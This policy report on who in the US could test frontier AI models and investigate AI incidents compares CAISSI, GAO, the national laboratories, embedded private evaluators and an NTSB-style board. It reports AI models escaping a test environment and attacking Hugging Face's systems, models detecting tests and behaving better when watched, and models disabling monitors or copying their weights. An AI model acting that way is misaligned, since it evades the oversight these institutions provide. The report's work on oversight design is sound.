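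| The center has about 30 staff | A small budget | Only if Congress also provided more money |
| Developers can refuse a test | Voluntary access | Only if it required access |

Trump wanted to rename the Defense Department the Department of War, but Congress had set its name by law, so his 2025 order could only make that a secondary title. No law set the center's name, and it changed twice in 16 months.

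Voluntary access has caused less trouble so far than one might expect. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed through changes of president and mission, three more companies joined, and developers often handed over models without their usual safeguards. Their cooperation has not been tested by a finding that would stop one of them from making a major release.

A duty to publish would have been the most useful protection in 2026. Congress could require the center to release a summary of each completed evaluation within a fixed time and send congressional committees the parts that would be dangerous to make public. The president could still choose who ran the center and, within the law's requirements, which tests its staff ran first. But officials could not withhold a completed report without breaking the law or persuading Congress to change it.

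## Where could AI models be tested with both access and independence?

No federal office today has both dependable access to unreleased models and the freedom to publish what it finds. Developers share models with CAISSI, but the White House can withhold CAISSI's reports. GAO can publish freely but has no models to test. Private evaluators gained much better access in the fall of 2026, though developers can still redact the evaluators' reports. Congress would probably do best to keep the testing in the executive branch, have GAO audit it, and require publication by law.

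### What testers need

Testers need a model long before the public gets it. Outside groups used to see mostly the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company's own staff may have been using the model for months. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, points to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outside testers usually get access. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so testers want to read a model's reasoning and training records.

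Testing an agent takes a lot of computing power, since one task can last hours and testers repeat it many times. Developers often supply the computers, which saves the testers money but may let the developers see the test questions. Testers with their own secure machines can keep the questions secret but must guard a copy of the model.

Frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times the maximum for most federal salaries, which is a little under $200,000 a year. Congress lets the Securities and Exchange Commission and other financial regulators pay more than most agencies, and it could do the same for AI testers in any branch.

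Some of those specialists also need security clearances, which can take many months, and all of them must keep companies' trade secrets. A federal employee who discloses them without legal authority commits a crime, while private evaluators are mostly bound by contracts and rely on their own security. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its system it had mistakenly exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

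Testers' freedom to report an unwelcome result depends on who can dismiss them, who can cut off their access and who decides what they may publish.

### Possible hosts in government

CAISSI already gets models from five leading developers but is short of people. METR has a team of six at Anthropic, and CAISSI would need its entire staff of about 30 to put a team that size at each of the five companies.

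The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have much more money. Los Alamos alone spends about $5 billion a year, and the weapons laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and thousands of scientists with nuclear clearances. Contractors run all but one of the laboratories, so most of their scientists are outside the civil service pay scales. The department's nuclear security agency began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024, and later worked with the company to build a filter that catches dangerous nuclear questions.

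The laboratories are less independent than their scientific reputation suggests. The energy secretary sets their priorities and can choose a new contractor to run a laboratory when the current contract ends. The laboratories also use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in their own research, so they might have to report serious problems with a supplier's model.

The NSA has excellent hackers and plenty of computers, but little expertise in biology. Its budget is secret, but a document leaked in 2013 put it at $10.8 billion. The NSA publishes security advice but keeps most of its findings secret, so the public might never learn of a problem it found. Its leaders also have little protection from dismissal. Trump fired the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 without giving a public reason.

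A testing unit in GAO would be freer to publish. GAO has about 3,500 employees and a budget of about $812 million, and the president cannot dismiss its head. But it has no right to demand a model, and developers would hesitate to volunteer one to an office that cannot keep information from Congress. A revived Office of Technology Assessment would have the same difficulty, and Congress would also have to remove the ban on operating laboratories from the office's statute.

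Congress could require developers to give their models to a congressional office, and the law might survive in court if the office only studied the models and reported to Congress. But the office could not punish a developer that refused, and it could not decide whether a model was safe enough to sell.

A commission could do both, and could charge developers for the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget of nearly $1 billion from the companies it regulates. It keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, who have a legal right to inspect it. This arrangement is probably the best American precedent for putting government testers inside AI companies. But the commission's members are no better protected from dismissal than other commissioners. Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

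### Britain's better-funded institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has much the same legal status as CAISI. It belongs to a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute established it, and developers share their models voluntarily. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute, four months before Lutnick renamed the American one.

But the British institute gets about £66 million a year, more than eight times CAISSI's $10 million, and has more than 100 technical staff. It could hire so many more people partly because AI companies generally pay less in London than in San Francisco. A higher salary limit doesn't explain the difference, since the institute's job advertisements have offered up to about £145,000, which is close to the American federal pay ceiling. The institute also publishes testing software that other evaluators use,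 and in December 2025 it released a report on trends across more than 30 models it had tested.

Both institutes belong to the executive, so the branch cannot explain the difference in size. Britain chose to spend more. British ministers may also find it easier to let their testers publish, since most of the companies that might object are American. But the ministers still care about their relations with those companies, and signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

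The UK AI Security Institute's funding did not guarantee it access to models. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had bypassed it, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

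Those fears soon looked reasonable. On September 25, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did, "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

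The administration had reversed itself by October 11, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

An American testing center with as much money as Britain's would therefore still be vulnerable if its access were voluntary. Its one advantage would be that Congress can pass laws that bind companies in California, whereas Parliament could at most set conditions for selling their models in Britain.

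### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise.

Anthropic started first. It announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work. The six evaluators have company laptops and desks and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

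METR may publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to the terms quoted in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). But Anthropic decides what falls into each category, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out.

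Two reports that METR published on November 5 had a broader restriction that let Anthropic redact anything not already public. One of them, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

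The other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help rival developers. That is a fair commercial reason, but readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators on November 16. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

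| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Main limit on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, for anything learned from employees |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
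| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published later |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo may report the refusal. For example, if an engineer said that managers had ignored a warning and OpenAI would not confirm it, Apollo could not publish the claim on the engineer's word, but it could say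 that OpenAI had declined to confirm information that mattered to Apollo's conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out in unusual detail the terms of a pilot that lasts only six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI provides the computing power but pays Transluce nothing. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can decline requests for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what it got. An independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. But the terms ban publishing results about internal models. If Apollo is right that much of the danger arises before release, the ban covers some of the results the public most needs.

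Transluce wrote that its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

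Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, and the bank cannot remove them. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's authority lasts only as long as Anthropic permits, and that METR's staff, as it acknowledges, have strong social ties to AI company employees. Unlike bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are normally confidential, METR can publish its findings.

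Private evaluators can also compare models from rival developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Meta is not among the five developers known to have an agreement with CAISI.

| Host | Access to unreleased models | Resources | Freedom to report bad results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Voluntary, from five developers | About 30 staff and $10 million a year | Weak without a duty to publish |
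| National laboratories | By agreement | Billions of dollars and many cleared scientists | Weak, since the energy secretary directs their work |
| NSA | Voluntary, under the June order | A large secret budget | Very weak, since it classifies most findings |
| GAO or a revived OTA | None without a new law or a willing developer | GAO has money and auditors but no frontier testing team | Strong |
| AI commission | Whatever its statute requires | Could charge developers fees | Weak to moderate, since the president can dismiss its members |
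| Licensed private evaluators | By contract, or by law if Congress requires audits | Market salaries, often with developers' money | Depends on the contract and on who pays |

### Government testers or a private market?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to do the independent checking at first. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a private market for this work does not yet exist and will take time to develop. Private assessors could gradually take over, but only with government approval, and the government would keep the power to act if they failed.

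The small number of developers supports this view. Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch. Khan adds that the government lacks access to the models, up-to-date methods and the developers' talent, but could acquire all three.

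Supporters of a licensed private market can answer that the government has had three years to acquire them and still has about 30 testers. Private groups can hire at market salaries, and a president cannot dismiss their directors. Private funding is also increasing. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, 20 times CAISI's appropriation.

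That money creates a conflict of interest. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI and agreed in 2025 to train about 30,000 of its employees to use Claude, so it has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A licensing law could reduce the problem by having the government assign an assessor to each developer and collect the fee. The Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings in 2010, but the final law left the decision to regulators, who never adopted the system.

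States also differ on whether to require third-party evaluation. Illinois now requires it, but legislators in California and New York removed the requirement from their bills before passing them, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

ARI's order seems right for biological, chemical and nuclear tests, which need clearances and secret information about weapons. Checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures needs neither, and private evaluators have already shown they can do some of it. They could start with these checks, under a license, while the government built up its own laboratory.

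### A tester, an auditor and a duty to publish

Congress could combine the strengths of two branches by having an executive center test the models and GAO audit the center's work. The center would be required by law to publish summaries of its evaluations, and GAO would also receive the parts of the evaluations that were too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish.

GAO could check the center's work without repeating every test. Each year its staff could compare the raw records from a sample of evaluations with the published summaries, and ask testers in private whether anyone had pressed them to change a result. They could also list important models the center had not tested. GAO's right to agency records would cover the records the center holds, so the auditors could do much of this without demanding anything from a developer.

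GAO could also test the center's testers. In 2007, GAO investigators created a fake company and obtained a license for radioactive material from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 28 days. GAO could similarly give the center a model that researchers had trained to hide a dangerous ability, and see whether the staff found it.

This arrangement should be constitutional as long as GAO only reports and has no power to approve or block a model's release.

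The biggest practical obstacle is that developers give access voluntarily. A developer that now shares a model in confidence might stop if the law required the center to publish bad results. If Congress required publication, it would therefore also need to require access and penalize refusal. It would also have to decide what happens when testing runs late. Khan notes that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers release them if CAISI missed a deadline. A president could weaken such a law by leaving the center short of staff.

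A duty to publish completed evaluations would also give officials a reason to stop an embarrassing one early. The statute should require the center to list every evaluation it starts and explain any that it abandons. Officials might still classify an embarrassing result. GAO's cleared staff could then read it and report it to the committees, but they could not publish it.

An AI statute should set rules for trade secrets before developers hand anything over. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing data it had submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality. The company had no claim to compensation for data it submitted when the law made no such promise. The statute should therefore specify what the center will publish and treat material from the earlier voluntary agreements separately.

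GAO's audits would come after many of the models were already on sale, so they would mainly discourage officials from slanting later reports. They would also depend on a Comptroller General willing to press the administration for records, and on a court willing to hear the case if the administration refused.

The center would still need more money. Even the $20 million a year in the House Science Committee's bill is only about a quarter of what Britain spends on its institute.

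## Who could investigate a serious AI incident?

Even well-funded testers will miss some dangerous behavior, and no federal office has the job of finding out afterward what went wrong. The FBI can investigate crimes, the FTC can investigate broken promises to consumers, and a congressional committee can investigate almost anything its majority cares about. Transport accidents have a specialist investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which makes no safety rules for the companies it investigates. The NTSB is still a good model for collecting evidence, but it has become a weaker one for independence because President Trump has dismissed two of its members since 2025. His administration has also tried to close a similar board that investigates chemical accidents and dismissed every member of another that investigated cyberattacks.

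### How the NTSB investigates a crash

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, an aircraft operator, such as an airline, must notify the NTSB immediately if a flight results in death, serious injury, or substantial damage to the aircraft. The operator must also report certain events in which nobody was hurt, such as an in-flight fire or the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays.

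The operator then must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and its internal memos about the event. Until the board takes custody, nobody may move the wreckage except to rescue people, protect the public or prevent more damage. Anyone who knowingly hides part of the aircraft can go to prison for up to ten years under the U.S. Code.

Investigators can enter the crash site and inspect any related record or facility. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil aircraft accident investigations*, only the board decides who tests a damaged part, how they test it and who may watch. In 2024 Congress also let the board demand the design data it needs to run its own simulations, so its engineers no longer have to rely on the manufacturer's simulations. Under the U.S. Code's *General organization*, the board can sue a company that ignores a subpoena, and a judge can punish continued refusal as contempt.

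The board has only about 400 employees, so it borrows experts from the companies involved. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that an airline or engine maker can become a "party" to the investigation if it has useful technical knowledge. The company may send engineers, who report to the board's investigators, but not lawyers. Parties check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis. They can propose their own findings, which the board makes public.

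This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because the people who know most about a failed part often work for the company that victims' families will sue. Around 2000, RAND Corporation researchers warned the board that this conflict could make the system unreliable in complex cases. The board can expel a party that breaks the rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company publicly discussed the evidence, though Tesla said it had decided to withdraw.

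Next, the staff work out the sequence of events and draft a finding of "probable cause". The members debate major reports in public and vote on them, while senior staff approve the rest. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a target of 12 to 24 months for the whole investigation.

The report usually comes with recommendations, which the board cannot enforce. The U.S. Code gives the transportation secretary 90 days to accept or refuse each one addressed to the department. A refusal must include reasons, and the public can read it.

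The public record can embarrass an agency, but it doesn't always produce quick results. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Six months after the National Transportation Safety Board made its final recommendations, The Washington Post published *After deadly DCA crash, changes have been slow to come, official says* (2026). In November, when the Army planned to resume practice flights in the area, the board's chair could only press for safety fixes first (Carter, *NTSB chief presses for safety fixes before Army resumes flights near DCA*, 2026).

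Finally, Congress has barred anyone suing for damages from using any part of a report that contains the board's findings. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* treats the investigators' factual reports separately, so a victim's family can still use the facts. The bar gives companies less reason to fight over the wording of the findings. A similar rule for AI incidents could make a developer's engineers more willing to admit that they had ignored an alarm, although a jury might still hear the admission as a fact.

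### Why the investigator should not be the regulator

The NTSB began in 1967 with ties to the Transportation Department. Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* explains that Congress separated them in 1974 because the department's regulators might have contributed to an accident. The department's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules and runs air traffic control. The law makes the FAA a party to every aviation investigation but bars the transportation secretary from helping to decide the cause.

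The board has used this freedom to criticize the FAA in ways an FAA official would have found hard to put in writing. Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?* notes that the board blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path in its report on the Washington collision. The board also listed weak FAA enforcement as a contributing factor in its report on the Alaska Airlines jet that lost a door plug in 2024.

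The same conflict could arise in AI. If CAISSI had tested a model that later broke into a hospital's computers, investigators would need to find out whether CAISSI's testers had missed the problem, or had found it and been overruled. Its staff could not credibly answer that question about their own work.

Separation has a drawback. Few people understand frontier models well, and a second office would compete for them. The party system could partly solve this. CAISSI could lend its testers to help establish the facts, and the investigators would then decide on a cause without them.

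### The chemical and cyber boards

Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board in 1990 on much the same plan, though the board did not start work until 1998. It investigates explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, and it can issue subpoenas but not regulations.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation of the Deepwater Horizon disaster shows why an investigator's jurisdiction needs a clear legal definition. After the oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, the board subpoenaed the rig's owner, Transocean. The company replied that the board had no authority over an offshore rig. The Justice Department went to court to enforce the subpoenas, and the board won on appeal in 2014 and finished its investigation in 2016. An AI developer could similarly dispute whether a model's misbehavior during internal testing was an "incident."

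The Cyber Safety Review Board had a much weaker basis and could not compel anyone to cooperate. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the next year with members from government and the technology industry. Jeff Greene, who led the White House team that drafted the order and later served on the board, describes its work in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025).

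The board's best work was its review of a 2023 intrusion at Microsoft, in which Chinese hackers broke into the company's email service and stole tens of thousands of messages from American officials. Microsoft cooperated, and the board concluded in March 2024 that the company could have prevented the intrusion and had a poor security culture. Microsoft's chief executive then told all employees to put security ahead of competing priorities. So a board without subpoena power can sometimes change a very large company, although Microsoft sells a lot of software to the government and had reason to stay on good terms with it.

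Greene still thinks the board should have limited power to compel cooperation, perhaps subject to approval by officials outside the board. He also thinks its designers made a serious mistake by tying it to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which helps companies during attacks. When the board began reviewing Chinese intrusions into telephone networks in late 2024, victims worried that whatever they told CISA would reach the board, and some were more comfortable talking to the FBI.

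A strong argument against putting an AI incident board inside CAISSI is that developers give its testers unreleased models voluntarily, and they might stop if another CAISSI office wrote reports about their failures. Greene suggested moving the cyber board's managers to the Office of the National Cyber Director. That office would be a poor place for an AI board at present, because its director, Sean Cairncross, reportedly helped order CAISSI to pause publishing.

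| | NTSB | Chemical board | Cyber board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute, 1974 | Statute, 1990 | Executive order, 2021 |
| Subpoena power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Membership | Five seats, confirmed by the Senate | Five seats, confirmed by the Senate | Officials and private experts, without Senate confirmation |
| Output | About 1,200 aviation investigations a year | More than 1,000 recommendations since 1998 | Three completed reviews |
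| Latest known condition | Down to the three members it needs for a quorum | Funded for fiscal 2026, with two members and no quorum | No members, though the order remains |

### Dismissals, empty seats and closures

On May 5, 2025, Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chair, whose term ran until the end of 2026. Senators protested in a letter that Trump had given no reason, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025).

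In March 2026 the White House removed Todd Inman, a Republican, from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'* (Funk, 2026) reports that the White House accused him of misconduct involving alcohol, which he denied. The board had more than 1,000 open investigations at the time.

Brown sued to get his job back and later brought a second case against John DeLeeuw, the former airline safety executive who had taken his seat. Judge Dabney Friedrich waited for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, then dismissed both suits on October 31, 2026. She held that NTSB members exercise executive power and that Congress therefore cannot protect them from dismissal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Deleeuw*. A court would probably rule the same way on an AI incident board with the same powers,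 even if the board never issued rules.

The NTSB is also short of members. Its new vice chair, Michael Graham, announced that he would retire on October 2, which would leave only three of the board's five seats filled unless someone joined first (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*). The board legally needs at least three members to act. If it then lost another, its staff could probably continue collecting evidence, but the board could not vote on a major report.

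The chemical board has survived several attempts to close it. Trump proposed ending its funding in his first term and again for fiscal 2026. Congress gave it $14 million instead, in a bill he signed on January 23, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget*. In his budget for fiscal 2027, the president again asks Congress to end the funding, according to CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*.

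But Congress can't fill the board's seats by itself. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reported that the two remaining members' terms end in February 2027. A president who nominates nobody could leave the board with money, fewer than 50 staff and no one to approve their reports. The board was still active in November, when it renewed a warning about equipment for shutting off leaks remotely. Its recommendations to two federal regulators about this equipment had been open for more than two years, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

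The cyber board was much easier to stop. A short memo from the acting homeland security secretary, made public on the administration's first full day in January 2025, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, citing the "misuse of resources" (SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*). The board's members had not finished reviewing the telephone intrusions. Trump kept Biden's order, so the administration could still appoint a new board. It had not done so by September 2025, when Greene wrote, and no later appointments are known.

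The Chemical Safety Board has stayed open because a statute protects it, while the Cyber Safety Review Board, which rested on an executive order, has stopped working. Even so, neither of the two statutory boards has stayed fully staffed.

### A committee inquiry or a temporary commission

Congress could also investigate an AI incident itself. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the House Transportation Committee's staff investigated for 18 months. They collected about 600,000 pages and published internal messages that showed Boeing employees worrying about the plane. In December 2020, Congress tightened the law on approving new aircraft. Congress did not need to create an agency for the inquiry, and the president could not dismiss anyone on it.

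It did need a majority that wanted to investigate. Democrats controlled the House at the time and wrote the final report without the Republicans. Committees also tend to lose interest when news coverage fades, and few have staff who could interpret an AI agent's logs.

A temporary commission can be less partisan. The best-known example is the 9/11 Commission, which Congress created in the legislative branch in November 2002, more than 14 months after the attacks. The president chose the chair and congressional leaders chose the other nine members, with five members from each party. A subpoena required either agreement between the chair and vice chair or six votes, so neither party could issue one alone.

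The 9/11 Commission began with $3 million and eventually got about $15 million. Its staff interviewed more than 1,200 people and reviewed about 2.5 million pages. The commission subpoenaed the FAA in October 2003 after discovering that the agency had not handed over everything it had requested. The commission reported in July 2004, and by December Congress had adopted its best-known proposal, a single Director of National Intelligence.

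Few commissions have that much influence. The one Congress created to study the 2008 financial crisis could also issue subpoenas, but its members divided along party lines, and its report came out in January 2011, six months after Congress passed its main financial reform. The 9/11 Commission had united members, sustained pressure from grieving families, and a report that arrived before Congress had decided how to respond.

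The 2002 law also provided for court orders against people who ignored the 9/11 Commission's subpoenas. An AI commission that worked for Congress probably could not seek such orders itself, so it would have to rely on a committee's subpoenas.

Zoë Baird, a former technology adviser to the Commerce secretary, cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026). Her October proposal would bring together congressional committee leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. They would have six months to make a first report on four subjects:

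- what the federal government should do about AI, and what abilities it lacks
- what developers and the businesses that use their systems should be responsible for, and how to enforce it
- how developers, agencies and allied governments should share information
- which international agreements are most urgent, including with China

Baird wants Congress ready to legislate by spring. The commission would have had to start quickly to meet that deadline, since one created in January 2027 would not report until July. Her plan is better suited to deciding what law to pass than to finding out why a particular model misbehaved. Developers could usefully advise on a reporting rule, but they should not vote on whether a rival was at fault. Baird does not say whether the commission should have subpoena power or how much it should cost.

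### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

A proper investigation would need OpenAI's records of what the models did and which alarms went off, Hugging Face's server logs, and copies of the two models exactly as they were that day.

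No federal AI law required OpenAI to keep any of this. Deliberately destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, and a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. But a developer's own lawyers initially decide what is relevant, and ordinary computer systems automatically delete old logs, often within weeks.

| Task | Who could have done it | Main obstacle |
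|---|---|---|
| Secure the logs | The FBI, with a search warrant | It would need evidence of a probable crime, and a model cannot be a defendant |
| Compel testimony | A grand jury, the FTC or a congressional committee | Grand jury evidence is mostly secret, and the others had to choose to act |
| Publish the findings | A congressional committee | It would first have to get the evidence |
| Order a fix | The FTC, through a settlement or a court | It would have to show deception or unfair harm to consumers |

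The actual response was slow and divided. House Democrats sent OpenAI their questions in August but had no power to demand answers. The FTC demanded documents in October, about three months after the disclosure. Having won the midterm elections, the Democrats should be able to issue subpoenas from January, almost half a year after the event. CAISSI could have asked for the logs on the first day, but OpenAI would have been free to refuse.

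If an AI board modeled on the NTSB had existed, OpenAI would have had to report the escape at once and keep the logs and models. OpenAI and Hugging Face would have become parties to the investigation and supplied engineers, as would CAISI if its staff had tested either model. The board could have published the basic facts within about a month, as the NTSB usually does after a major crash, and its conclusions a year or so later.

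It still could not have ordered OpenAI to change anything. If investigators found the same weakness in other developers' test environments, they could warn those developers privately and recommend a fix. Only a regulator with authority over AI testing could require the fix, and no such regulator exists.

Congress could ensure that evidence is preserved, the most urgent part of an investigation, without creating a board. A statute could require every large developer to report an escape and freeze the records automatically, and the Justice Department could prosecute those that didn't. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced days after the disclosure, includes duties of this kind. A congressional office could then receive and analyze the reports without exercising executive power.

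### Where the comparison with plane crashes breaks down

The NTSB has already investigated an AI failure. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's records showed that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing how it classified her. The board blamed the inattentive safety driver and also criticized Uber's safety practices and weak government oversight. Twenty months after the crash, the board had a convincing account of it, largely because the car had recorded what its software was doing.

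Investigating a language model should be easier than investigating a plane crash in one respect, because investigators with the right model, instructions and software can repeat an AI agent's task as often as they can afford. They need to repeat it because a model's behavior varies from run to run. If an agent attempts to escape in one run out of 200 on average, investigators would have only about a 63% chance of seeing an attempt in 200 runs, and would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance.

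Even then, the model might detect that it was in a test and behave better than it did the first time. The websites and computers it dealt with may also have changed. The cause could be hard to identify, too. Investigators could probably find the gap in the test environment that let the model out, but explaining why it looked for a gap might mean examining months of training, and researchers may not know how to interpret what they find.

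A hacking incident also has no clear end. Greene points out that a plane crash is over when investigators arrive, while an intruder may still be inside the network, and the people trying to remove it should not have to stop for interviews. He would start a review only after the victims had contained the attack. Delaying interviews sounds right for AI incidents too, but the order to preserve evidence should come immediately.

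Secrecy is easier to manage. The NTSB puts its factual reports in a public file, but the law bars it from releasing cockpit voice recordings, so it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. An AI board could similarly explain which safeguards failed and how long the staff took to notice, while withholding details that would help an attacker. It matters most who decides what to withhold. Anthropic chose what to redact from METR's reports in the fall of 2026, whereas a government board would hear the company's objections and then decide for itself.

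AI investigators would have much less practice than the NTSB's staff, who handle more than a thousand cases a year and can notice when the same part fails in different planes. The cyber board completed three reviews in three years, and Greene thinks one of those did not need a government board. A small permanent staff could use the time between investigations to track old recommendations and look for patterns, as the NTSB's staff does.

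Near misses would give investigators more to study. Aviation also collects these through a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The FAA asked NASA to run the system because people are wary of confessing to their regulator. AI engineers might use a similar system to report a monitor that failed overnight or an agent that got hold of a password, especially if their employer could not find out who filed the report.

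Deciding what developers must report would be the hard part. AI agents break minor rules often, and a requirement to report every violation would overwhelm a small office. A short list would be a better start, covering events such as a model reaching a network its operators had closed to it, disabling a monitor or copying its own weights. The NTSB's list of reportable events is similarly specific, and the board has amended it several times since 1988.

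## Where do the bills of 2026 put AI oversight?

The main federal AI bills of 2026 all put oversight in the Commerce Department. None would give the job to an independent commission or to an agency that works for Congress. By early December none had become law, and any still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Seven proposals deal most directly with who would oversee frontier models.

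| Proposal | Who would do the work | Main powers or duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | CAISSI, under a director chosen by the Commerce secretary | Voluntary standards, and licensing of private assessors | Discussion draft; its core became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) | A new under secretary of Commerce, chosen by the secretary | Binding rules, licensing and emergency orders | Referred to two House committees, with no known vote |
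| FRONTIER Act revision (November) | An Office of AI Security in Commerce, under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary | An evaluation program and power to block dangerous models | Summary published November 19 |
| SAFE AI Act (November) | A new regulator in Commerce | An evaluation program and power to block dangerous models | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (December) | A new regulator in Commerce | Approval before a model's release | Introduced in the Senate |
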